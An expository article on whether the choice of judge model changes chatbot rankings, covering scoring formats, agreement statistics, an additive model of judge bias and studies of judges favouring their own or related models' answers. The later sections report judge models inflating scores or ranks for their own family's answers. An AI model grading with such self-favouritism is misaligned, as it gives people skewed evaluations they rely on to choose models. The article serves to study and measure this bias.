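# Does the choice of judge model change chatbot rankings, and do yes/no rubrics prevent it?

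## How models grade other models, and what makes two judges rank them differently

Many different replies to an open-ended question such as "help me word this complaint to my landlord" could be good, so a program cannot grade them by matching their text against a reference answer. People can grade them, but slowly and at some expense. Since about 2023, many developers have therefore used another language model to do the grading, a practice that researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. The judge reads a question and an answer and returns a grade. The models whose answers it grades are the candidates, and their average grades over hundreds or thousands of questions determine their ranking.

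If two judge models read the same answers and rank the candidates differently, the ranking depends partly on the choice of judge. Anyone who picks a model from the top of the list is relying on that choice without seeing it. Prosa, a study from May 2026, reported that rankings no longer changed with the judge once judges gave yes/no verdicts on many narrow criteria, which three judges had helped to filter. Whether this should work in general depends on what goes into a judge's score and which parts of it a list of criteria can affect.

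### One request, graded three ways

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models follow instructions. One of its requests asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with the word "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the reviews. Suppose a model writes ten lively reviews and a good summary, but the seventh review is two sentences long.

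Under holistic scoring, the judge reads the request and the answer and returns one number, such as 8 out of 10. The best-known prompt for this is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Under this prompt, the judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, writes a short explanation, and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't specify how much creativity should count against accuracy, or what separates a 7 from an 8. A second judge that gives more weight to format could read the same answer correctly and still give it a 6.

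In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two candidates' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This removes the need for a scoring scale, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Many benchmarks therefore run each comparison twice, once in each order. Comparing twenty candidates with one another means judging 190 pairs per question, so the usual shortcut is to compare each candidate with one fixed baseline model.

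In binary rubric scoring, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion on a list instead of giving an overall impression. The InFoBench rubric for the hotel request has eight criteria, including whether the text has exactly ten reviews from ten customers, whether each review is one sentence long, and whether the summary has two sentences. Qin and colleagues count even a small deviation as a failure, so the candidate fails the review-length criterion because of its one long review and passes the other seven.

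Something must then turn verdicts into a score. InFoBench adds up every pass in the whole benchmark and divides by the total number of criteria:

share met = (sum of r over all requests i and criteria j) / (sum of m over all requests i)

where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and m is the number of criteria for a request. Because the sum runs over the whole benchmark, a request with eight criteria carries four times the weight of a request with two. Other aggregation rules are possible. The hotel answer scores 0.875 under the share rule and zero under a rule that demands every criterion, which means that a change of rule can reorder candidates while every verdict stays the same.

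Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, take their terms for these formats from educational testing. They call a single overall grade holistic and a yes/no proposition atomic. Analytic grading falls between the two, with the judge scoring a few broad dimensions, such as clarity and accuracy, separately.

### Where the formats came from

The benchmarks that set these patterns date from 2023 and 2024. Their usual judge was some version of GPT-4, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they ranked. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, had 80 two-turn questions and popularised both the 1-to-10 grade and the pairwise prompt. AlpacaEval compared each candidate with a baseline on 805 instructions and reported the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) later added a regression that removes the advantage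 of longer answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, built from 500 difficult user prompts. It also compared candidates with a baseline, and the judge gave its preference on a five-point scale. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave each of its 1,024 tasks a checklist of five to ten questions, but the judge used the checklist only as a guide to a single 1-to-10 score or pairwise verdict. InFoBench, meanwhile, had calculated its score directly from yes/no verdicts.

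HealthBench (2025) used rubrics on a much larger scale. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, and some describe things an answer should avoid. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) scored HealthBench answers in the now typical way. It had GPT-4.1 give a yes/no label for each criterion, then used the points to combine the labels into one score. Points won on one criterion can therefore make up for points lost on another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, instead sets a threshold for how much of the rubric an answer must cover.

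Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores are "likely to fluctuate more than relative pairwise results" if the judge changes.

### Measuring agreement between judges

Two judges can agree about the order of the candidates, or about individual verdicts, and these are different achievements with different statistics.

For order, the common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Take the difference d between each candidate's position under the two judges, square it, and add up. With n candidates and no ties,

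ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of candidates that both judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If four candidates finish A, B, C, D under one judge and A, C, B, D under another, B and C have each moved one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs match and one does not, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A third, blunter measure counts the candidates that hold the same position under both judges, which here is two of the four.

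If two judges rank ten candidates and disagree only about which of the top two is better, the sum of squared rank differences is 2, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/990 = 0.988. With twenty candidates, the same disagreement gives ρ = 0.998. The Spearman correlation can therefore be near 0.99 even when the judges disagree about first place, which may be all a reader of the leaderboard wanted to know. Swapping the bottom two gives the same coefficient, though few people would care about that change. Counting identical ranks can instead overstate disagreement. If one judge moves the last of ten candidates to first place and changes nothing else, no ranks match, although 36 of the 45 pairs are still in the same order.

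The choice between Spearman and Kendall correlation also changes how good a result looks. Li and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of twenty models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On the same data, Arena-Hard had a Spearman correlation of 0.932 and a Kendall correlation of 0.800, while MT-Bench had 0.899 and 0.642. A Kendall correlation of 0.642 means that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena disagreed on the order of about 18% of model pairs, or 34 out of 190. MT-Bench's scores were also so close together that only 22.6% of pairs had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Much of its ranking was therefore uncertain even before any change of judge.

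Li and colleagues graded Arena-Hard with four different judges. The resulting rankings correlated with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, at 0.952 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.770 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 for Llama 3 70B. These figures also limit how closely the judges could have agreed with each other. A Spearman coefficient is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks, so two rankings that correlate with a third at 0.952 and 0.705 can correlate with each other at 0.89 at most. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B must therefore have disagreed about much more than a single swap at the top of the ranking.

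For single verdicts, the plain measure is percent agreement: how often two judges give the same label to the same thing. It depends heavily on what counts. On MT-Bench's first turn, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human graders 66% of the time with ties included and 85% with ties left out. It depends just as heavily on how lopsided the labels are. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 criteria. By luck alone they would agree on about 82 of them, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

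κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Judges with those pass rates who agree on 82% of criteria have a kappa of zero. If each had passed half the criteria, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 82% would give a kappa of 0.64. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers as a win for either side or a tie. They then excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The remaining two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.482, which implies chance agreement of about 35%.

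Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and to rating scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from random labels, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained people graded each answer. All three gave the same grade 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.28. *Play Favorites* attributes the gap to heavily skewed labels, the same problem as in the 90-in-100 example. Any of these numbers is hard to interpret without the pass rate.

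Two judges can agree on almost every verdict and still rank candidates differently, because the ranking depends on whether their disagreements are concentrated on particular candidates. Suppose two judges each give 1,000 verdicts on candidate A and 1,000 on candidate B. Judge 1 passes A 800 times and B 780 times. Judge 2 gives the same verdicts, except that it fails A on 40 criteria that Judge 1 passed. The judges agree on 98% of verdicts, and kappa is about 0.94, but Judge 2 ranks B first because it passes A only 760 times. If the judges had instead disagreed on 400 verdicts, spread evenly over both candidates and in both directions, agreement would have dropped to 80%, but each candidate's total would have stayed about the same.

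### The parts of a judge's score

An additive model makes that precise. Write the score that judge j gives candidate c on question q as

score = μ + a(j) + b(c) + g(j,c) + noise.

Here μ is the overall mean, a(j) is the judge's leniency (its tendency to score every candidate high or low), and b(c) is the candidate's quality. The judge-candidate interaction, g(j,c), is how much higher or lower the judge scores that candidate than leniency and quality account for. Noise is the variation from question to question. Awuni and colleagues use the same decomposition for pairwise support, where by convention the interactions sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

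Subtract the scores that one judge gives to candidates A and B. The overall mean drops out and so does leniency, which leaves

difference = [b(A) − b(B)] + [g(j,A) − g(j,B)] + noise.

Two judges that differ only in harshness rank chatbots in the same order. The order flips when a judge's bias towards chatbot B over chatbot A exceeds A's lead in quality.

In an invented example, two judges score three chatbots on a 100-point scale, and the mean score is 70. Judge 1 is lenient and adds 5 points to every score, while Judge 2 is strict and subtracts 5. Chatbot A is 4 points better than average, B is average, and C is 4 points worse. Judge 1 also gives A 3 extra points and takes 3 from B, while Judge 2 does the opposite. As a result, Judge 1 ranks A above B, 82 to 72, and Judge 2 ranks B above A, 68 to 66.

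| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, leniency only | 79 | 75 | 71 | A, B, C |
| Judge 2, leniency only | 69 | 65 | 61 | A, B, C |
| Judge 1, with interaction | 82 | 72 | 71 | A, B, C |
| Judge 2, with interaction | 66 | 68 | 61 | B, A, C |

The 10-point difference in leniency between the judges did not change the order. The 3-point interaction reversed the top two because it shifted their scores in opposite directions, changing the gap by 6 points when A led by only 4. C was too far behind for an effect of this size to change its place. Switching judges is therefore more likely to reorder models whose scores are close together.

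In this decomposition, the quality term b(c) is only the candidate's average standing with the judges in the experiment. If every judge overrates long answers, a candidate that writes long answers gets a higher b(c). The judges still agree with each other, so the error can only be detected by a comparison with something outside the panel.

Dubois and colleagues published figures that can be used to test the model. They calculated length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval with three different judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large), using the same GPT-4 Turbo baseline each time.

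| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

The order is the same in every row, and Dubois and colleagues call the ranking "surprisingly stable", but the gaps between candidates vary by judge. Mistral Large was the most lenient judge, with an average of 39 against 31 for GPT-4 Turbo and 27 for Claude 3 Opus. It also gave itself about 3.3 points more than the additive model predicts from the judge's leniency and the candidate's average standing, and gave Claude 3 Opus 3.0 points fewer. This cut Opus's lead over Mistral Large from an average of 8.3 points to 2.0. The order stayed the same because these four candidates were far apart. An interaction of this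 size between judge and candidate would have changed the order if neighbouring candidates had been 2 points apart. These figures are rough, because the calculation cannot separate interaction from noise with only one number per cell, and win rates do not add up as neatly as the model assumes.

Favouritism is the most obvious source of interaction between judge and candidate. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they considered their data too limited to support a conclusion. Later work, including that of Awuni and colleagues, has measured favouritism between models from the same developer. Judges without favourites can also produce an interaction if they weigh qualities differently and the candidates have different strengths. Suppose two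 judges both give A 9 for accuracy and 5 for detail, and both give B 6 for accuracy and 8 for detail. If the first judge puts 70% of the weight on accuracy and 30% on detail, it scores A at 7.8 and B at 6.6. If the second reverses those weights, it scores A at 6.2 and B at 7.4. Neither judge has made a mistake, because the holistic prompt didn't specify the weights.

Uneven use of the scale is another, less obvious cause. Spiliopoulou and colleagues allow for part of it in their regression, which gives each judge a slope as well as a level. When the human-graded quality of an answer rises by one point, one judge's score may rise by 0.9 and another's by 0.4. A different slope alone only widens or narrows the gaps between candidates, but a judge that compresses one part of the scale more than another can change their order. Suppose candidate A writes two answers worth 7 each, and candidate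 B writes one worth 9 and one worth 4. A judge that reports those values puts A ahead, 7.0 to 6.5. Another judge avoids low marks and scores the 4 as a 6, which puts B ahead, 7.5 to 7.0. Both judges rank the four answers in the same order, and they disagree about the candidates only because averages depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

Closely bunched scores also make every other problem worse. In the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, nine models graded one another's answers, and most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When scores are this close, an interaction of 0.02 between judge and candidate can move the candidate several places in the ranking.

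### What splitting a judgement into criteria can change

The usual argument for rubrics is statistical. A single impression contains an error, and an average of many small verdicts lets errors cancel. Suppose a rubric has K criteria, each verdict has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two verdicts on the same answer have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are K variances of size s² and K(K − 1) covariances of size r·s², and taking the average divides the total by K²:

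variance of the average = [K·s² + K(K − 1)·r·s²] / K² = s² × [(1 − r)/K + r].

The first part shrinks as the number of criteria, K, increases, but the second does not depend on K. The table gives the remaining variance as a fraction of s².

| Correlation between errors | 1 criterion | 10 criteria | 30 criteria | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
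| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

If a judge's errors on different criteria are independent, averaging ten criteria removes nine tenths of the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it removes less than two thirds, and adding twenty more criteria helps little. Errors on the same answer are likely to be correlated. A judge that likes an answer's confident tone may pass it on clarity, completeness and accuracy, and will repeat the same mistake on two criteria that test nearly the same thing.

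Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reach the same conclusion from a more general starting point. They bound the probability that a weighted sum of verdicts prefers the worse of two answers. The bound falls as the square of the criteria's average usefulness rises relative to the variance of their combined errors, which includes the covariance between every pair of errors. The argument assumes that each criterion is at least slightly informative, and a rubric can make judgments less accurate when that assumption fails. On JudgeBench, a set of hard answer pairs, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone. The paper's repairs follow from the bound and consist of splitting broad criteria, discarding those that favor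 worse answers, merging duplicates, and giving correlated criteria less weight.

On a large benchmark, though, cancelling noise across criteria matters little, because the benchmark already averages over questions. Suppose a very noisy judge's error on one answer has a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100. Over 1,000 conversations with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error in a candidate's average is 20/√1000, or 0.63 points. If the judge used ten criteria, with the same error per verdict and a correlation of 0.3 between those errors, it would be 0.38 points, a reduction of a quarter of a point. On a benchmark the size of MT-Bench, with 80 questions, the same change would reduce it from 2.2 points to 1.4, which might justify the extra verdicts.

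The interaction between judge and candidate stays the same size however many questions are asked. If a judge adds 3 points to a candidate on average, it does so over 80 conversations or a million, and more questions only make the estimate more exact. Tastes that vary from question to question do average out, as when a judge likes a candidate's poems but dislikes its recipes. So if two judges still rank candidates differently after 1,000 conversations, and the gaps are larger than a point or so, this question-level noise is unlikely to be the explanation. Rubrics can then help only by reducing the interaction itself.

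Yes/no rubrics might prevent judges from ranking chatbots differently, for three reasons. First, a rubric fixes the weights. In the accuracy-and-detail example, the judges agreed on every mark, so they would no longer disagree if both used the rubric's weights. Second, narrow criteria leave less room for taste. Whether a text has exactly ten reviews does not depend on how charming the reviews are. Third, judges who can only answer yes or no have no rating scale to use differently.

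Each of these reasons has a weakness. Fixed weights are still a choice, made by the rubric's writer instead of the judge. Many criteria are also not narrow. Qin and colleagues concede that some of theirs ask whether a text is "helpful", which graders find hard to agree on. And differences in strictness, which cancel in the additive model, need not cancel when the judge has to say yes or no. Suppose candidate A clearly passes 70 of 100 criteria, clearly fails 10, and is borderline on 20, while B clearly passes 80 and clearly fails 20. A lenient judge passes the borderline cases and scores A at 90 and B at 80. A strict judge fails them and scores A at 70 and B at 80. The difference in leniency has become an interaction between judge and candidate, because A had more borderline answers than B.

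Early evidence that splitting a grade into yes/no criteria makes graders agree more came from people. Qin and colleagues had three experts grade five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with a score from 1 to 5 and then with yes/no criteria. They converted both sets of grades into verdicts about which of two models had done better. Agreement among the experts, measured by a version of kappa for several graders, rose from 0.284 to 0.532. The gain was, if anything, larger on the easier instructions (0.241 to 0.537) than on the harder ones (0.302 to 0.493), although the easier ones contained more of the vague criteria. The experts always used the criteria second, after reading every answer once, and that alone may have increased their agreement. The comparison also looks at instructions one at a time, so it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements were scattered or concentrated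 on the same model. Several judges would have to grade every candidate on the same questions to find that out.

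## Experiments in which every judge grades every candidate as a whole

Researchers test whether judges favour particular candidates by running crossed experiments, in which every judge grades every candidate's answers to the same questions. Awuni and colleagues ran one with four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and answers to 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. No judge graded answers it had written itself. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of families on every prompt, in both orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts.

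If a judge picked the same family in both orders, that family got one point. If the winner changed with the order, each family got half a point. A family's support from a judge is its average score over all prompts and opponents. The two families in each comparison share one point, so the four families' support from any one judge always averages 50%.

### Telling favouritism from quality

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three is an unreliable test of family preference, because it doesn't account for how good each family's answers are. Even a fair judge would give the strongest family more support than the rest, and a biased judge from the weakest family might only lift that family to the average. By this test, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, since it gave Qwen 62.0% support and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The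 Yi judge looks fair, with a gap of −0.4 points. But the judges as a group also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest, so these gaps may partly reflect answer quality.

Comparing judges on the same candidate solves this. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so Qwen's lift is 7.6 points. Yi's lift is just as large.

| Family | Support from its own judge (%) | Its judge's average support for the other families (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) | Gap within the judge | Lift with the candidate fixed |
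|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The additive model explains the difference. Here a judge's support for a family is 50 + b(c) + g(j,c), where b is the family's quality and g is the judge-candidate interaction. For any one judge these extra terms sum to zero over the four families. If family f's own term is b(f) + g(f,f), the other three must average minus one third of it, which gives

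gap within the judge = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f,f)].

With the candidate fixed, b(f) is the same for every judge and drops out. The interactions for one candidate also sum to zero across judges, so

lift with the candidate fixed = 4/3 × g(f,f).

In the experiment, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, and the lift had one of −0.24. Both measures average 6.7 points over the four families because the quality terms cancel. The faulty comparison therefore gives the right overall amount of favouritism but the wrong split among judges.

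A lift of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4) is large compared with the differences between model families. Averaged over all four judges, support was about 56% for Qwen, 52% for Llama, 48% for Gemma and 44% for Yi, so neighbouring families were only about 4 points apart. Awuni and colleagues also compared the lift with the median gap between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten, which was 1.09 points. That comparison is rough, because support in this panel and an AlpacaEval win rate are different quantities.

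The direction of the family effect is more certain than its size. The effect stayed about the same when the researchers controlled for quality with human verdicts. But it was only 3.9 points on the WildBench prompts, and it fell to 3.7 when they removed the Qwen judge. It ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 variants of the analysis.

Family preference also changed who won individual comparisons. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, the panel's result differed from that of a balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Each comparison covers a single prompt, and some of these changes would cancel out when the results are combined into a ranking.

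### Answer order

Many verdicts in the same experiment depended on which answer the judge read first. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, 55.4% of pairs got a different winner. The rate was 42.1% for the Qwen judge, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Random inconsistency alone cannot make a judge name different winners more than 50% of the time when the order of two answers is swapped. If a judge picks one of the answers with probability p in either order, its two picks differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, it names different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 0.5. Gemma's 78.8% matches a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

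Running every comparison in both orders cancels this bias, but a pair whose verdict flips with the order becomes a tie, which removes any family preference on that pair from the data. Among pairs where the order made no difference, the family lift was 21.1 points. Judges less affected by order, especially Qwen, contributed more of these pairs, so this figure is not a better estimate of the true lift.

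Newer judges depend much less on order. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. These models gave the same verdict in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs, compared with 44.6% for the four older families.

### Whether familiar text explains the preference

A judge may favour answers from its own model family because the text is familiar to it. Language models assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a given judge. Awuni and colleagues measured this over the first 400 characters of every answer. On average, judges gave each token a probability of about 0.50 when the answer came from their own family and 0.25 when it came from another.

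They then used a regression to predict each judge's support for a candidate from several factors, including the candidate's estimated quality, the length of its answer and whether the candidate and judge belonged to the same family. Sharing a family raised the odds of support by about 35%. This figure fell to about 12% when the regression also included how much more predictable the candidate's answer was than its opponent's. In log-odds, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

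This result doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because in this kind of regression, adding a strong predictor can change the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to them. Models in a family also share training data and methods, which could make their text predictable to one another and, separately, lead them to favor the same kinds of answers. Predictable text may also be clearer. Settling the question would require changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

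*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to that experiment by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both candidates' answers in the same style while keeping the content. Before the rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers a win rate 18.7 points higher than a panel of outside judges did. Afterwards, the difference was 7.2 points. So wording matters, but the rewriting would have weakened any preference for a style, whether or not it came from familiarity.

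### Favouritism on absolute scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues looked for favouritism in absolute scores and used human graders to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, then graded all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The regression has this form:

judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + adjustment for the quality being graded + noise.

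The self-preference term applies only when a judge grades its own answer, and the family term only when it grades another model in its family. In the paper's worked example, the slope is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's own answer and another model's answer, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was small, but it was roughly as large as the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which was only about 0.02 out of a maximum of 1.

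Human scores are an imperfect control because they may capture only part of the real difference in quality. The regression then removes only that part, and the rest can look like a strong model's favouritism towards itself. Two of the three models with positive self-preference were among the strongest in the group, which is consistent with this problem, but the third, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the candidate's family. The method also assumes that, apart from favouritism, judges and people reward the same qualities. If a judge rewards length more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression counts that difference as self-preference, though controlling for length changed the results little.

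### Eight judges of medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each judge then read all eight answers to a question at once, without the models' names and in random order. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst.

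Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answers. The average difference was 1.22 places, out of a possible seven.

| Judge | Places higher than other judges put its answers | Points higher than other judges scored its answers (0–5) | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
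| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra shows the lowest self-preference when measured by scores and the second highest when measured by ranks. It scored its own answers three quarters of a point lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly everyone else's. This can happen when a judge is strict overall but less strict with its own answers. Differences in overall leniency affect comparisons of raw scores between judges, but not rankings. Someone auditing only the scores would have concluded that Terra was biased against itself.

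Ranks have a different problem, because answers already ranked near the top have little room to rise. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Claude Opus 5 could raise its own answers by at most about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, so GPT-5.6 Sol could raise its own by up to about 3.7 places. The order of judges in the table is therefore not a fair ranking of how biased they are.

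The effect was big enough to change which model came first. The eight judges together put Claude Opus 5 first, with an average rank of 1.89, and Terra second, with 3.37. With Terra as the only judge, Terra would have come first. It ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its competitors' answers, so even if it put itself above the other six models every time, it must have put itself above Opus on at least 56% of questions.

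Judges favoured their own answers by a similar margin whether or not they saw the models' names. On 200 questions, the average advantage was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. Removing the five grading criteria also made little difference. On 100 questions, judges who ranked answers on overall quality alone favoured themselves by 1.26 places. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, citing other work on yes/no criteria in support. However, their own test only removed five broad 0-to-5 scales, which judges were free to ignore when ranking the answers. In 200 simulated consultations, where judges read a whole conversation between a model and a patient, the advantage was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

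### Regrading public leaderboards

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ten models as both judges and candidates on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. They calculated a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each candidate under each judge. The standard deviation of a candidate's rating across judges averaged 158.5 points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 71% of comparisons. Judges rated themselves anywhere from 38% below to 90% above the average rating the other judges gave them.

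Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used four judges to regrade ten candidates on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a Kendall correlation of only 0.42 to 0.64 with the rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which means that roughly 8 to 13 of the 45 pairs of candidates were in the opposite order. Other pairs of judges from different families agreed more. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected from model generations, price tiers and existing leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten repeat runs, but only 8 held under every judge that tested them.

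Some of that disagreement is noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same top groups in all ten runs, but the Sonnet judges' top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs. A limit on answer length cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, and the correlations on that benchmark are sensitive to this limit.

Han and Kim found the widest spread. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, along with the users' votes, and had five judges grade the same pairs. They then compared each judge's ranking of the nine models with the ranking from the votes.

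| Judge | Kendall's τ with the voters' ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

Haiku ordered 2 pairs differently from the voters and Luna 15, so Haiku and Luna must have ordered at least 13 pairs differently from each other. The Kendall correlation between their rankings was therefore at most 0.28.

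With only nine models, a low correlation doesn't prove that a judge favours certain models. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but at random, and every real judge's correlation fell within the simulated range. Their evidence for favouritism comes instead from comparing how often each judge and the voters preferred a given developer's models. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developer's models more than voters did. Haiku favoured its developer's models less than voters did, and Luna favoured Anthropic's models instead of OpenAI's. Keeping a developer's models from judging one another would therefore remove only part of the interaction between judges and candidates.

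Two people can also run the same benchmark as documented and still use different judges. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) points out that Arena-Hard's documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

### What stands in for true quality

Nobody running these experiments knows the true quality of an open-ended answer, so each design needs a substitute measure. The choice of measure affects what looks like bias.

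Awuni and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues both measure favouritism against the opinions of the other judges. If a model notices a real strength in its own answer that the other judges miss, this method counts it as favouritism. Awuni and colleagues also had human labels as an outside check, but the two people who supplied them agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. Ansari and colleagues published their results before physicians had finished reviewing the medical answers, so their study shows that judges disagree in a consistent direction, but not that a judge is wrong about its own answers.

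In an example from Chen, Wang and colleagues, whether a judge seems to favour its own answers depends on which judges it is compared with. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama judge gave the same Qwen answers 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased in its own favour. But a panel of three outside judges gave them 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen underrated its own answers.

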